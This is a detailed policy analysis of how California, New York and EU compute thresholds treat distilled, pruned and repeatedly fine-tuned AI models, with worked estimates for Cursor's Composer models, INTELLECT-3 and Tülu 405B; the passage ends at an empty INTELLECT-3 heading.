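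When a student starts from existing weights, the model they came from is its preceding foundation model. Training the student on the teacher's answers is ordinary fine-tuning, so the new total includes the compute used to train the starting model but not the teacher's, unless the teacher was the starting model. Developers sometimes prune a teacher, removing some of its layers or other parts, and then train what is left to imitate the full model. In that case, the teacher is the preceding foundation model.

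The following students all have 30 billion parameters and learn from the 1.2 × 10^26 teacher in the earlier example:

| Starting point | Further training | Total (operations) | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 10 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Another company's model, trained with 1.8 × 10^24 operations | 10 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10^24 | No |
| A pruned copy of the teacher | 10 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

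The three students could be equally capable. The totals leave out the compute the teacher used to generate data or probabilities. That compute arguably counts as "computing for" the training, but adding it would not change any of the answers.

A company that prunes someone else's frontier model therefore produces a frontier model, but it becomes a frontier developer only on the whole-model reading. A developer that prunes its own frontier model is already a frontier developer, and it must report on the student if the change is substantial.

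Under this treatment, a large developer could release a very capable model without a transparency report by distilling its frontier model into a student trained from scratch and selling only the student. It would not have deployed a frontier model. It would keep its other duties for the teacher, but the public would get no report on the model people use. A regulator might argue that the student is "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", especially if the developer sells it under the teacher's name with "mini" added. That is a strained reading of "version", because the two models may share no parameters.

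### A provider's own distillation in the EU

Under paragraph 23 of the European Commission's guidelines, which mentions distillation by name, anything a provider develops downstream of its large pre-training run is part of the same model. If a provider prunes its own model and trains the pruned version to imitate the original, the pruned version is clearly part of the original model's lifecycle.

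A student trained from scratch is harder to classify. The Commission defines a large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. A student that learns from a teacher's probabilities over 10 trillion tokens has had such a run of its own, which suggests that it is a new model. The AI Office's draft made this explicit by treating a company's models as distinct when each had its own large pre-training run, but the final guidelines omit that sentence. One could therefore argue that a distilled student is always "downstream" of its teacher's pre-training, since the Commission would otherwise have had little reason to mention distillation in that paragraph.

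Whether the student counts as part of the teacher model or as a separate model matters most when the teacher has systemic risk. If it is part of the same model, it falls under the teacher's risk assessment and security measures, even if its own training took only 10^24 FLOP. If it is separate, it is an ordinary general-purpose model with much lighter duties. When the teacher doesn't have systemic risk, the provider might prefer to treat both as one model so that it has only one set of documents to maintain. The definition of a large pre-training run supports treating a student trained from scratch as a new model. Treating the student as part of the teacher model would do more to stop a provider from avoiding its duties by releasing only students.

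### Synthetic data and the teacher's compute in the EU

If the student is a separate model, the annex's counting rules determine its total. For the student trained on 10 billion tokens, the 4 × 10^21 FLOP used to generate the data would count toward the 10^25 threshold unless the data were public, and the teacher's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would not count.

This can matter for a student close to the threshold. Suppose a provider trains a student with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on 1.5 trillion tokens from the 200-billion-parameter teacher. Generating those tokens took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the total is 1.01 × 10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission. If the provider published the data, the total would fall to 9.5 × 10^24. The Commission made this exception because people may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data. That makes sense for a company that collects text from the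 web, but less for one that generated the data itself. Few companies would publish such a valuable dataset just to stay below the threshold, since their competitors could then use it too.

The annex does not distinguish between data from a provider's own model and data from someone else's. A company that buys 1.5 trillion tokens of answers through another developer's interface should apparently count the compute used to generate them, even though the other developer's computers did the work. The threshold concerns how much compute went into the model, not who supplied it. But the buyer usually doesn't know the teacher's size. If the teacher has between 50 billion and 500 billion active parameters, generating the answers took between 1.5 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A buyer whose student had otherwise taken 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train could not tell whether the total exceeded the threshold.

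It is less clear whether running the teacher counts when the student is trained to match its probabilities. The teacher processes existing text and adds its probabilities, which may or may not qualify as generating data. The annex's general rule favors including this work because it makes the student more capable, and the exclusion for teachers covers only their training.

That exclusion also conflicts with the annex's rule on existing weights when a student is pruned from its teacher. The exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", where the parent is the teacher. Read alone, it would let a provider leave out all of the teacher's training compute even when the student inherited the teacher's weights. The rule on existing weights should prevail, because a pruned student contains part of the teacher and has not merely learned from its answers. A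 student pruned from a 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP teacher would then be well above the EU's 10^25 threshold, and it would also be above the 10^26 threshold in California and New York.

Technology's Legal Edge says that distilled models keep the original model's compute, which is therefore right for pruned students. It may also be right in effect for a provider's own students, if paragraph 23 makes them part of the same model, but it is wrong for a student that another company trains from scratch.

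The one-third test does not apply to a company that trains a new student model from scratch on another model's answers, because the company is the student's developer, not a modifier.

If the company starts from someone else's weights, it compares its own compute with a third of the compute used to train those weights. For a 30-billion-parameter model trained with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a third is 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The company would reach this after distilling about 3.3 trillion tokens if only the student's training counts, or about 1 trillion if the teacher's generation counts too. The 3.3 trillion figure is probably the relevant one for an ordinary general-purpose model, because the Commission counts only parameter updates for such models.

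The test is almost impossible to meet for a company that prunes someone else's very large model. A third of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP is 4 × 10^25, and a 30-billion-parameter student would have to train on more than 200 trillion tokens to use that much. The company would become a provider only if the Commission found a significant change on other grounds.

### How much capability a student gains

The case for a distillation rule depends on how closely students match their teachers. Pistillo and Villalobos collect several early results, including experiments with a method called MiniLLM in which the best distilled models performed as well as ordinarily trained ones with 60% less compute. Each operation spent on such a student could therefore be counted as 2.5 ordinary ones.

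They recommend that regulators assume a saving of up to about tenfold. Most of their evidence for the tenfold figure compares model sizes. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the language model it learned from, and Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on outputs from ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. A smaller model saves compute in the relevant sense only if it performs as well as the larger one, which these ratios alone do not show. All of these models also date from 2023 or earlier.

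A tenfold adjustment would have an effect similar to New York's abandoned rule. A student model would reach the 10^26 threshold after 10^25 operations of its own, which would cost about $7 million at 2024 prices, compared with the $5 million in New York's rule. Neither approach would cover the common case in which a company spends a few thousand dollars distilling a specific skill into an existing model.

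*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025), a study from Apple, found that distillation uses compute more efficiently than ordinary training if a suitable teacher already exists or will teach several students. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, it usually does better to train the student directly. Ordinary training also catches up with distillation given enough data and compute. A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student, because the gap between the two can become too large. These results count against adding a teacher's entire compute to a student's total, because distillation saves the student some compute but does not give it all the capability that the teacher's compute produced.

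The best-known distilled models came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek used its reasoning model, R1, to help produce about 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned six existing open models on them without reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, the student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems, compared with 79.8% for R1. A base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead reached only 47%. These results show that a student can acquire most of a teacher's ability in one area with very little additional training. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass over them would be 8 billion tokens, or less than 0.05% of the 18 trillion tokens on which the 32-billion-parameter model was originally trained. The competition has just 30 problems and tests a narrow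 skill, so the results do not show that the student matched R1 in general.

New York's original rule would not have counted these students, or any other model distilled from R1, as frontier models even if they had cost more than $5 million, because R1's training compute was far below 10^26 FLOP. R1's base model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

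### Distillation without permission

Developers have accused competitors of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These are claims by interested parties, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the student models improved.

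If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would produce 32 billion tokens. With the teacher and student sizes from the earlier example, generating these tokens and training on them once would take about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or one part in 5,400 of the state threshold. Regulators cannot use a compute threshold to detect distillation on this scale, whoever does it.

New York's original act might have brought such cases to the state's attention in another way. Its list of safety incidents included "unauthorized use of a frontier model", so a large developer would have had to report unauthorized distillation within 72 hours if the distillation provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's amended text has no such category. Its nearest equivalent covers only unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, and distilling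 a model through its interface doesn't require access to the weights.

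## Repeated modification and chains of modifiers

A developer may update its own model many times, an outside modifier may change the same model more than once, and several modifiers may each build on the previous one's version. Small additions can add up to a lot of compute in all three cases, but the laws treat the cases differently.

### A developer that updates its own model

In California and New York, compute from a developer's own updates accumulates, because each version's total includes the total of the version before it. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 5 × 10^24 in each update. The fourth update brings the total to exactly 10^26, and the fifth takes it past the threshold, making the model a frontier model. The developer used all the compute itself, so it is a frontier developer on both the whole-model and the own-compute reading. If it planned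 all five updates from the start, it may already have been a frontier developer then, because the definition also covers a person who "intends to use" enough compute.

A model's total includes its own compute and that of the models it was built from, but not that of parallel versions. If the developer makes five specialized versions directly from the 8 × 10^25 model, each has a total of 8.5 × 10^25 operations. None of them is a frontier model, although the developer has used 1.05 × 10^26 operations altogether.

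Parallel versions are harder to classify in the EU, because the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. Suppose a provider trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then makes ten specialized versions using 3 × 10^23 FLOP each. The total for each version is 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but if all ten count as one model, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. The guidelines do not address this case. The lower figure seems right, because the annex's general rule is to count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and training one version does not add to the capabilities of the others.

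Gradual updates also weaken the states' rule that a developer must report on a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Neither act specifies which earlier version to compare against. A developer that compares each update only with the previous one might never find a substantial change, even if the model after 20 updates differs greatly from the one in its last transparency report. It would be better to compare each update with the last version the developer reported on.

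EU law already has a fixed baseline of this kind for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change can be substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the system's initial conformity assessment. CERRE adds that general-purpose systems have no such assessment and so lack a reference point for judging later changes.

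### One outside modifier that makes several changes

Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further four times, using 3 × 10^23 FLOP each time. Each round uses 10% of the original compute, but the four together use 40%, which is above the one-third threshold. Orrick notes that the guidelines do not specify whether to add the rounds together. It advises companies to track their modifications continuously, because the guidelines emphasize a model's whole lifecycle and the AI Act counts compute cumulatively.

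The wording of the guidelines also supports adding the rounds together. The European Commission describes a downstream modifier as "distinct from the original provider". A company can't be distinct from itself, so its own previous version can't be the original model, as it would have to be if each round counted separately. The original model must be the one the company got from someone else, and all four rounds are changes to it. The company would then become a provider in the fourth round and would probably have to account for the data from all four, so it should keep records from the beginning.

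Only training that ends up in the same version should count. If the original developer releases a new model every year and the company repeats its fine-tuning on each one, using 20% of the original compute every time, the company will have used a total of 60% after three years, but no version will have received more than 20%.

Under the state laws, every round of modification counts toward the model's total compute. On the own-compute reading, each round should also count toward the threshold of 10^26 operations for the modifier's own compute. A modifier that added 2 × 10^25 operations a year to the same model would pass that threshold in the sixth year.

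### What "original model" means in a chain

The one-third test compares the compute used for a modification with "the training compute of the original model", but the European Commission does not define "original". In a chain of modifiers, "original" could mean the first model or the one that the latest modifier started from.

If it means the model just before, each modifier can add just under a third of the total so far, which multiplies that total by almost 4/3. If it means the first model, each modifier can add just under a third of the first model's compute, however large the total has become. For a first model trained with C FLOP, the upper limits after n modifiers are:

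preceding model as the original: (4/3)^n × C

first model as the original: (1 + n/3) × C

| Number of modifiers | Growth if the original is the preceding model | Growth if the original is the first model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 times | 1.33 times |
| 4 | 3.16 times | 2.33 times |
| 8 | 9.99 times | 3.67 times |
| 16 | 99.8 times | 6.33 times |
| 27 | About 2,360 times | 10 times |

Eight modifiers can increase a model's total compute almost tenfold without any of them passing the one-third threshold, if each measures the compute it adds against the preceding model's. If they must all measure against the first model's compute, the same growth takes 27 modifiers.

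Suppose training the first model took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. After seven such modifiers the total is about 9 × 10^24, and the eighth raises it to about 1.2 × 10^25, past the threshold for presumed systemic risk. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, the eight would spend about $7.6 million in total, including about $2.1 million by the last one. Under the AI Act, the resulting model would be presumed to match the most advanced models, but none of the eight would clearly have to notify the Commission or assess the risks. Few real chains are likely to grow this fast. If each modifier added 1% of the preceding total, tenfold growth would take 232 modifications.

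The wording suggests an answer between the two, in which the original model is the latest version that has a provider. The guidelines pair the "original model" with an "original provider", who may tell the modifier how much compute the original provider used. A modifier normally becomes a provider only by exceeding the threshold. If it does, its version would be the original model for the companies that modify it next. If no modifier exceeds the threshold, the first model remains the original.

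The best argument for treating the preceding model as the original is recital 97, which says that general-purpose models may be modified "into new models". Each new model could then be the original for the next modifier. But this reading fits poorly with the Commission's reason for choosing a relative threshold, which was that the same modification takes more compute on a model with more parameters. A model usually keeps the same number of parameters along a chain, yet under this reading the eighth modifier could train on about 7.5 times as many tokens as the first before becoming a provider.

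Neither reading fully prevents a model's total compute from growing as different parties modify it in turn, because each modifier counts only its own work. The Commission could add up all the modifications since the last version that had a provider, but "the training compute used for the modification" is hard to read as including work by unrelated modifiers.

Compute is only an indicator, so the Commission could also argue that the eighth modifier had significantly changed the model. It would still have to decide which earlier model to compare the new one with, because eight small changes can add up to a large one. CERRE describes a similar problem in a hospital where several AI systems feed into one another. A routine update to the system that scores patients' surgical risk can make a separate warning system less reliable, even though nobody has changed the warning system and no single change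 is substantial.

### A chain that passes 10^26 operations

In the following chain, company D trains a model from scratch, and E, F, G and H each train the previous company's version further:

| Company | Operations used | Model's new total | Frontier developer on the whole-model reading? | Frontier developer on the own-compute reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | No | No |
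| E | 1.8 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 | No | No |
| F | 1.6 × 10^25 | 9.4 × 10^25 | No | No |
| G | 1 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| H | 10^21 | 1.04001 × 10^26 | Yes | No |

The chain contains no frontier developer on the own-compute reading, even though G and H have both produced frontier models. On the whole-model reading, G and H are both frontier developers, as is anyone who fine-tunes the model after them. H's training cost about $700, and H may not know that the model had already passed the threshold. The state definitions make no exception for a developer that doesn't know the model's total compute.

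In the EU, D would be the provider of a systemic-risk model. E, F, G and H would each use less than a third of the compute of either D's model or the preceding one. If the modifications counted together, F's would bring the total to 57% of D's compute, and F would become a provider.

### What a later modifier can find out

To calculate the total under the state laws, G needs figures from D, E and F. A longer chain doesn't make the estimate less accurate, because if each true figure is within 30% of the reported one, the true total is also within 30% of the reported total. A missing figure is a bigger problem, because G can count the parameters in F's weights but can't tell from them how many tokens each earlier company used.

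The state laws do not require D, E or F to disclose anything about this model, because their versions are below the threshold. Even a frontier developer can leave compute out of its transparency report.

In the EU, providers must give documentation to companies that build on their models, but it need not include training compute, and providers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to supply it at all. A modifier that stays below the threshold normally has no obligations to the next company, so the records can stop at the first small modification. The modifier also doesn't have to inform the original provider, according to Orrick, even though the guidelines seem to leave that provider responsible for the modified version.

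A modifier needs the compute figures for every earlier model in the chain if it compares its work with the preceding model, but only the first model's compute if it compares with the first. Because the total can only grow along a chain, a modifier that adds less than a third of the first model's compute is below the threshold under either comparison. If it can't estimate the first model's compute, one of the Commission's substitute thresholds applies. The substitute is 100 times higher for systemic-risk models than for others, and the modifier may be unable to tell which one applies without the missing figures.

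Orrick recommends contracts that require modifiers to report their changes, supply documentation and allow audits. Such a contract binds only the company that signs it, so each company in the chain would have to impose the same terms on the next. Imposing these terms is risky for providers of open models, because a license counts as free and open-source only if people can freely modify and redistribute the model. The Commission allows such a license to require attribution, to require that modified versions be shared under comparable conditions and to include proportionate safety restrictions. It's uncertain whether a duty to report compute would fit any of these categories, and a provider whose license didn't qualify could lose its open-source exemption.

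### Deliberate splitting

A company might also split a modification to stay below a threshold. Dividing one training run into several shorter ones would achieve little, because the state laws count all of them and the guidelines probably do too. Dividing the work among several companies could be more effective.

Suppose two subsidiaries of the same parent modify another developer's model one after the other, each using 30% of the original compute, so that neither passes the one-third threshold. When several organizations develop a model together, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. If the parent organizes the work and releases the result under its own name, the full 60% should count against the parent, because it had the model developed. If the second subsidiary releases the model instead, the Commission could argue that the first was working on the second's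 behalf, but it would need evidence of a common plan. That evidence would be harder to find if the first subsidiary had published its version for anyone to use. Without it, the Commission could still argue that the second subsidiary's changes were significant in themselves.

SB 53 does not combine affiliates' compute, but the parent might still be a frontier developer itself. The definition in AGORA's text covers a person who "initiated the training of" a frontier model and intended to use enough compute, and a parent that planned and paid for the whole project arguably did both. Under the New York State Senate's text, the state could more simply treat the subsidiaries as one developer because they acted in concert. Neither argument applies to an ordinary chain, in which companies that don't know each other build on published weights.

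A company can also avoid the count by not training the model. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how users of high-risk AI systems might steer a model with written prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so they can argue that they have not substantially modified the system. The effect may be the same, but the added training compute would be close to zero, even under a rule against splitting.

### Remedies and their cost for small developers

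Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning toward a legal threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate", so a developer could not avoid the rule by training in installments. They derive the figure from a scaling law. Reducing a model's prediction error by 2%, which they treat as the smallest reliably detectable improvement, takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%. Because the scaling law describes pre-training, it is only a rough guide to fine-tuning on specialized data.

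They expect the rule to spare small developers because they estimate that 15% of the compute for a 10^26 FLOP model would cost more than $15 million. This argument is convincing when one developer does all the fine-tuning, but they do not specify whether the aggregate includes other companies' work. If it does, a company like H could push the aggregate past 15% by spending a few hundred dollars. If it doesn't, modifiers who each add just under 15% of the preceding total could still increase that total tenfold in 17 steps. The cost argument is also weaker for the EU's lower threshold, because 15% of the compute for a 10^23 FLOP model costs only about $10,500 at Heim and Koessler's prices.

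Thresholds set at a fixed amount of compute would make chains of modifications much less useful for avoiding duties. In the AI Office's April 2025 draft, the modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model became a provider at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Growing a model from 1.2 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in steps below that amount would have taken about 3,600 modifications. But the draft would also have made anyone who spent about $2,100 on compute for a modification a provider. Its separate rule for modifications that take a model past 10^25 FLOP would have been less burdensome, but it covered only modifiers who knew or should have known the original compute, and those at the end of a long chain are the least likely to meet that condition.

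California could combine the compute of corporate affiliates, as it already does with their revenue. This would add no burden for independent developers, but a start-up whose owner also controls other AI companies would need to know how much compute those companies had used on the same model.

For unrelated companies, the easiest remedy would be a running total of training compute. Each modifier would publish the total it received with the model and the compute it added, which it could quickly calculate from the model's size and the number of training tokens. Pistillo and Villalobos consider it impractical for regulators to track ordinary fine-tuning, and report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. With running totals, a regulator would need to check only the versions near a threshold, though some modifiers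 would make mistakes or ignore the rule.

The Commission could then add up all the changes since the last version with a provider and make the company that crosses the one-third threshold responsible. It could exempt small modifiers who added less than 1% of the total. It would take a chain of 29 exempt modifiers to increase the total by a third. But 1% of the compute for a 10^23 FLOP model costs only about $700, so very small developers would also need an exemption based on a fixed amount.

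Regulators could also measure the change in the model directly. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* describes a proposal to decide whether a modified model is new by assessing how its behavior has changed, using tests or simpler proxy measures. If regulators compared the model with its last documented version, it would not matter how many companies had modified it since, or whether they had used any compute. But every modifier would have to assess its model, and good tests cost far more than counting tokens. For high-risk systems, CERRE suggests that regulators publish examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, with numerical thresholds where possible. Similar lists for general-purpose models would let small developers skip the tests for routine changes.

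## How much compute real modifications use

How often the modification rules apply depends on how much compute modifiers use, and few modifiers publish that figure. The available figures range from about 0.001% of the original model's compute to more than five times the original model's compute.

### Cursor's Composer models

The largest known modifications come from Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a programming model, without mentioning that it was built on another company's model. Employees of the Chinese company Moonshot AI found that Composer 2 was their own open model, Kimi K2.5, with further training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Cursor then confirmed this.

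eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to Cursor's Lee Robinson, only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the original model. Cursor's own training would then have used about three times the original model's compute, or about nine times the one-third threshold. The Decoder describes the figure as a quarter of the pre-training, but Digital Applied (2026) quotes Robinson saying "the compute spent on the final model", which supports eWeek's version.

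Outsiders can't check the claim. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes further pre-training, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning, but does not give the number of tokens or operations for either. Moonshot confirmed both kinds of training in a message quoted by Willison (2026) but gave no figures either. Robinson was answering critics who accused Cursor of hiding the original model, so he had a reason to emphasize Cursor's own contribution. It is also unclear whether he was comparing operations, chip-hours or money.

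Even so, Composer 2 very probably exceeds the one-third threshold. It would fall below only if the original model accounted for more than three quarters of the total compute, rather than one quarter. Leaving out the compute for generating attempts in reinforcement learning would bring it below the threshold only if parameter updates made up less than a ninth of Cursor's own compute. Updates made up 27% even in the earlier example of a developer that trains on only one attempt in eight.

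The absolute amounts are less certain. Digital Applied gives 15.5 trillion training tokens and 32 billion active parameters for Kimi K2, which Moonshot developed into K2.5. Those figures imply 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a minimum for K2.5 because Moonshot trained it further. By Robinson's ratio, Cursor added at least 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of at least 1.2 × 10^25. If Moonshot used another 15.5 trillion tokens to turn K2 into K2.5, all three compute estimates double. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, the minimum compute Cursor added would cost about $6 million.

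Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that the model, released in May 2026, builds on the same version of Kimi K2.5. This time Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total compute, according to the company's figure in The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Cursor therefore added about 5.7 times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, for a total of at least 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

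A rough outside estimate is more than three times the minimum. In the X post *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute* (2026), a user called elie calculates that Composer 2.5's budget could have trained a model with 200 billion active parameters on 56 trillion tokens, which would take 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator can therefore still be unsure of the total after a modifier discloses its ratio.

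### INTELLECT-3 and smaller modifications

The start-up Prime Intellect made the open model INTELLECT-3 from GLM-4.5-Air, which has 12 billion active parameters. The paper *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The work took two months on 512 Nvidia H200 chips, including test runs.

The first stage was one pass over about 217 billion tokens, which takes 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The second stage had 800 steps and added 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP if each step used about 33 million tokens, as in the first stage. The team's list of datasets could also mean that the second stage was two passes over some 220 billion tokens, which would take 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, but Senghaas and colleagues describe the second stage as the smaller one.

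The compute for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because the paper does not give the total number of tokens. The training used 128 chips to update the model and 352 to generate attempts. If the 128 chips had run for the full two months at 50% utilization, they would have performed about 3.3 × 10^23 operations. The true figure is probably far lower, since the two months also included the fine-tuning and test runs.

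If the original model was trained on 15 to 25 trillion tokens, in line with other open models of its time, its training used between 1.1 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. INTELLECT-3's added compute would then be at least 1% of the original model's and probably well below 30%.

The split between the chips also shows how the hardware-based method can overstate compute. Generating attempts takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on them, yet it occupied almost three times as many chips, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data. If Prime Intellect had assumed 50% utilization for all 512 chips over two months, it would have reported 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about as much as the original model's training used and far above the one-third threshold. A company that uses this method for reinforcement learning needs separate utilization figures for the two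 groups of chips.

Most modifications are much smaller. To test one of its training tasks, the same team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 884 examples. It then ran 122 steps of reinforcement learning with 512 attempts per step. If every example and attempt had 10,000 tokens, the fine-tuning would have taken about 2 × 10^17 FLOP and the reinforcement learning updates about 1.5 × 10^19. At 2024 prices, the whole run would cost about $10.

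The table compares these models with two modifications mentioned earlier, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student and one training stage of Tülu 405B. It counts only the compute used to update parameters, except for the Cursor models, where the company's percentages may also include compute used for generation.

| Modified model | Original model | Original compute (FLOP) | Added compute (FLOP) | Added ÷ original | Source of the figures |
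|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | Kimi K2.5 | At least 3.0 × 10^24 | At least 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.7 | Ratio disclosed by Cursor, via The Decoder; amounts estimated |
| Composer 2 (2026) | Kimi K2.5 | At least 3.0 × 10^24 | At least 8.9 × 10^24 | 3 | Ratio disclosed by Cursor, via eWeek; amounts estimated |
| INTELLECT-3 (2025) | GLM-4.5-Air | 1.1–1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^22 to 3.3 × 10^23 | 1–30% | Estimated from details in Senghaas and colleagues and an assumed number of original tokens |
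| DeepSeek's student (2025) | Open model with 32 billion parameters | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 0.04% | Estimated from the number of examples and an assumed length |
| Test run on Qwen3-4B (2025) | Qwen3-4B | 2.4 × 10^23, if trained on 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^19 | 0.006% | Estimated from details in Senghaas and colleagues and assumed lengths |
| Tülu 405B, one stage | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^20 | 0.001% | Estimated by Erben and colleagues |

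In the table, only Cursor's two ratios come directly from a modifier. The other figures are estimates, and several could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Errors that large would not move any of the models across the one-third threshold, except possibly INTELLECT-3.

The table fits the European Commission's view in July 2025 that few modifications might yet meet the one-third test, since only the two models from 2026 clearly meet it. But the table includes only publicly described modifications. Cursor did not mention Kimi K2.5 until outsiders found it, so other companies may have made large modifications that nobody has noticed, and a regulator can't apply the test to a model without knowing that it was built from another.

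### Whether later training is growing

According to Epoch AI's figures, all training after pre-training used at most about 11% as much compute as pre-training when legislators drafted the AI Act. The proportion is far higher for Cursor's two models, but some of Cursor's own training was further pre-training, and the company has not published how much.

Cursor's use of compute also rose quickly from one model to the next. Composer 1.5 used more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the first Composer, according to MPost's *Cursor Taps SpaceX Power*, but the first Composer's amount is unpublished, so the multiple can't be converted into a share. Between Composer 2 in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 in May, Cursor's own training grew from 3 to 5.7 times the compute used to train the same original model. If the percentages behind these figures measure the same thing, that is an increase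 of almost 90% in two months.

Both companies had reasons to train for longer. Cursor's researchers gave three versions of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of further pre-training, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also scored higher after the reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-3's test results were still rising when Prime Intellect stopped training, and the team planned to continue.

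This is better evidence of growth among modifiers than among the largest developers. Cursor's ratios are high partly because Kimi K2.5 took relatively little compute to train. For a model pre-trained with 10^26 operations, a ratio of 5.7 would require another 5.7 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $400 million at 2024 prices. Senghaas and colleagues name OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as models that improved greatly through reinforcement learning, but they do not say what share of each model's compute went to it.

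Large modifications may also be a temporary stage for a growing company. Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and plans to use ten times as much total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* gives the increase as ten to twenty times and reports that in June 2026 Cursor's founders expected to release the model within weeks. The one-third test will not apply to that model, because there is no original to compare it with.

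The figures also weaken Heim and Koessler's case for counting only pre-training. A regulator that counted only Moonshot's work would have missed about three quarters of the compute behind Composer 2. To count Cursor's further pre-training as well, it would have had to separate that from the reinforcement learning, which can't be done from Cursor's published figures.

### Three models under all the rules

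Cursor made Composer 2 through a large modification to a model below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Prime Intellect made a moderate modification for INTELLECT-3, and the Allen Institute for AI made a very small one for Tülu 405B, whose base model was well above the threshold.

| Step | Composer 2 | INTELLECT-3 | Tülu 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (FLOP) | At least 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.1–2.1 × 10^24 | About 3.8 × 10^25 |
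| Above 10^26 (California and New York)? | Almost certainly not | No | No |
| Above 10^25 (EU)? | Very probably | No | Yes |
| Added more than a third of the original? | Very probably | Probably not | No |
| Revenue above $500 million? | Yes, counting SpaceX, but it makes no difference | Makes no difference | Makes no difference |
| Modifier's duties in California and New York | None | None | None |
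| Modifier's duties in the EU | Those of a systemic-risk provider | Probably none | None |

#### Composer 2

Composer 2's minimum total is 12% of the states' threshold, and it would be 24% even if Moonshot's further training doubled the estimate. Composer 2 is therefore not a frontier model, and it does not make Cursor a "frontier developer" under either reading of the term.

The revenue test would matter only if the model were above 10^26 operations. Digital Applied reports that Cursor passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue in November 2025. That figure projects current subscriptions over a full year, so the company's 2025 revenue could have been below the $500 million threshold. SpaceX has since bought Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, and the test includes affiliates' revenue, so Cursor's own revenue no longer matters much.

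In the EU, by contrast, Cursor would be the provider of Composer 2 if it offers the model to customers there, because it used about nine times the compute needed to meet the one-third criterion. Including Kimi K2.5's compute, the model's total is at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is presumed to pose systemic risk, even though Kimi K2.5 itself probably stayed below the threshold. Cursor would therefore have all the duties of a systemic-risk provider, without the grace period for older models.

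Cursor could argue that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model, but it would be difficult to show that the model cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks. Cursor's researchers do describe it as specialized entirely in coding, and The Decoder reports that the next model should work beyond coding. But the Commission counts code as text, and its examples of models that are too narrow include ones that only transcribe speech or play chess. Composer 2 can also answer questions, write plans, search the web and monitor long-running jobs.

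A better argument might be that Composer 2 does not match the most advanced models outside programming. The Commission would consider test results, and Cursor would need some from other fields to support this argument. Its own programming benchmark would not help, because Composer 2 scored 61.3, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 63.9. It is unclear whether Cursor has notified the Commission or made either argument.

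#### INTELLECT-3

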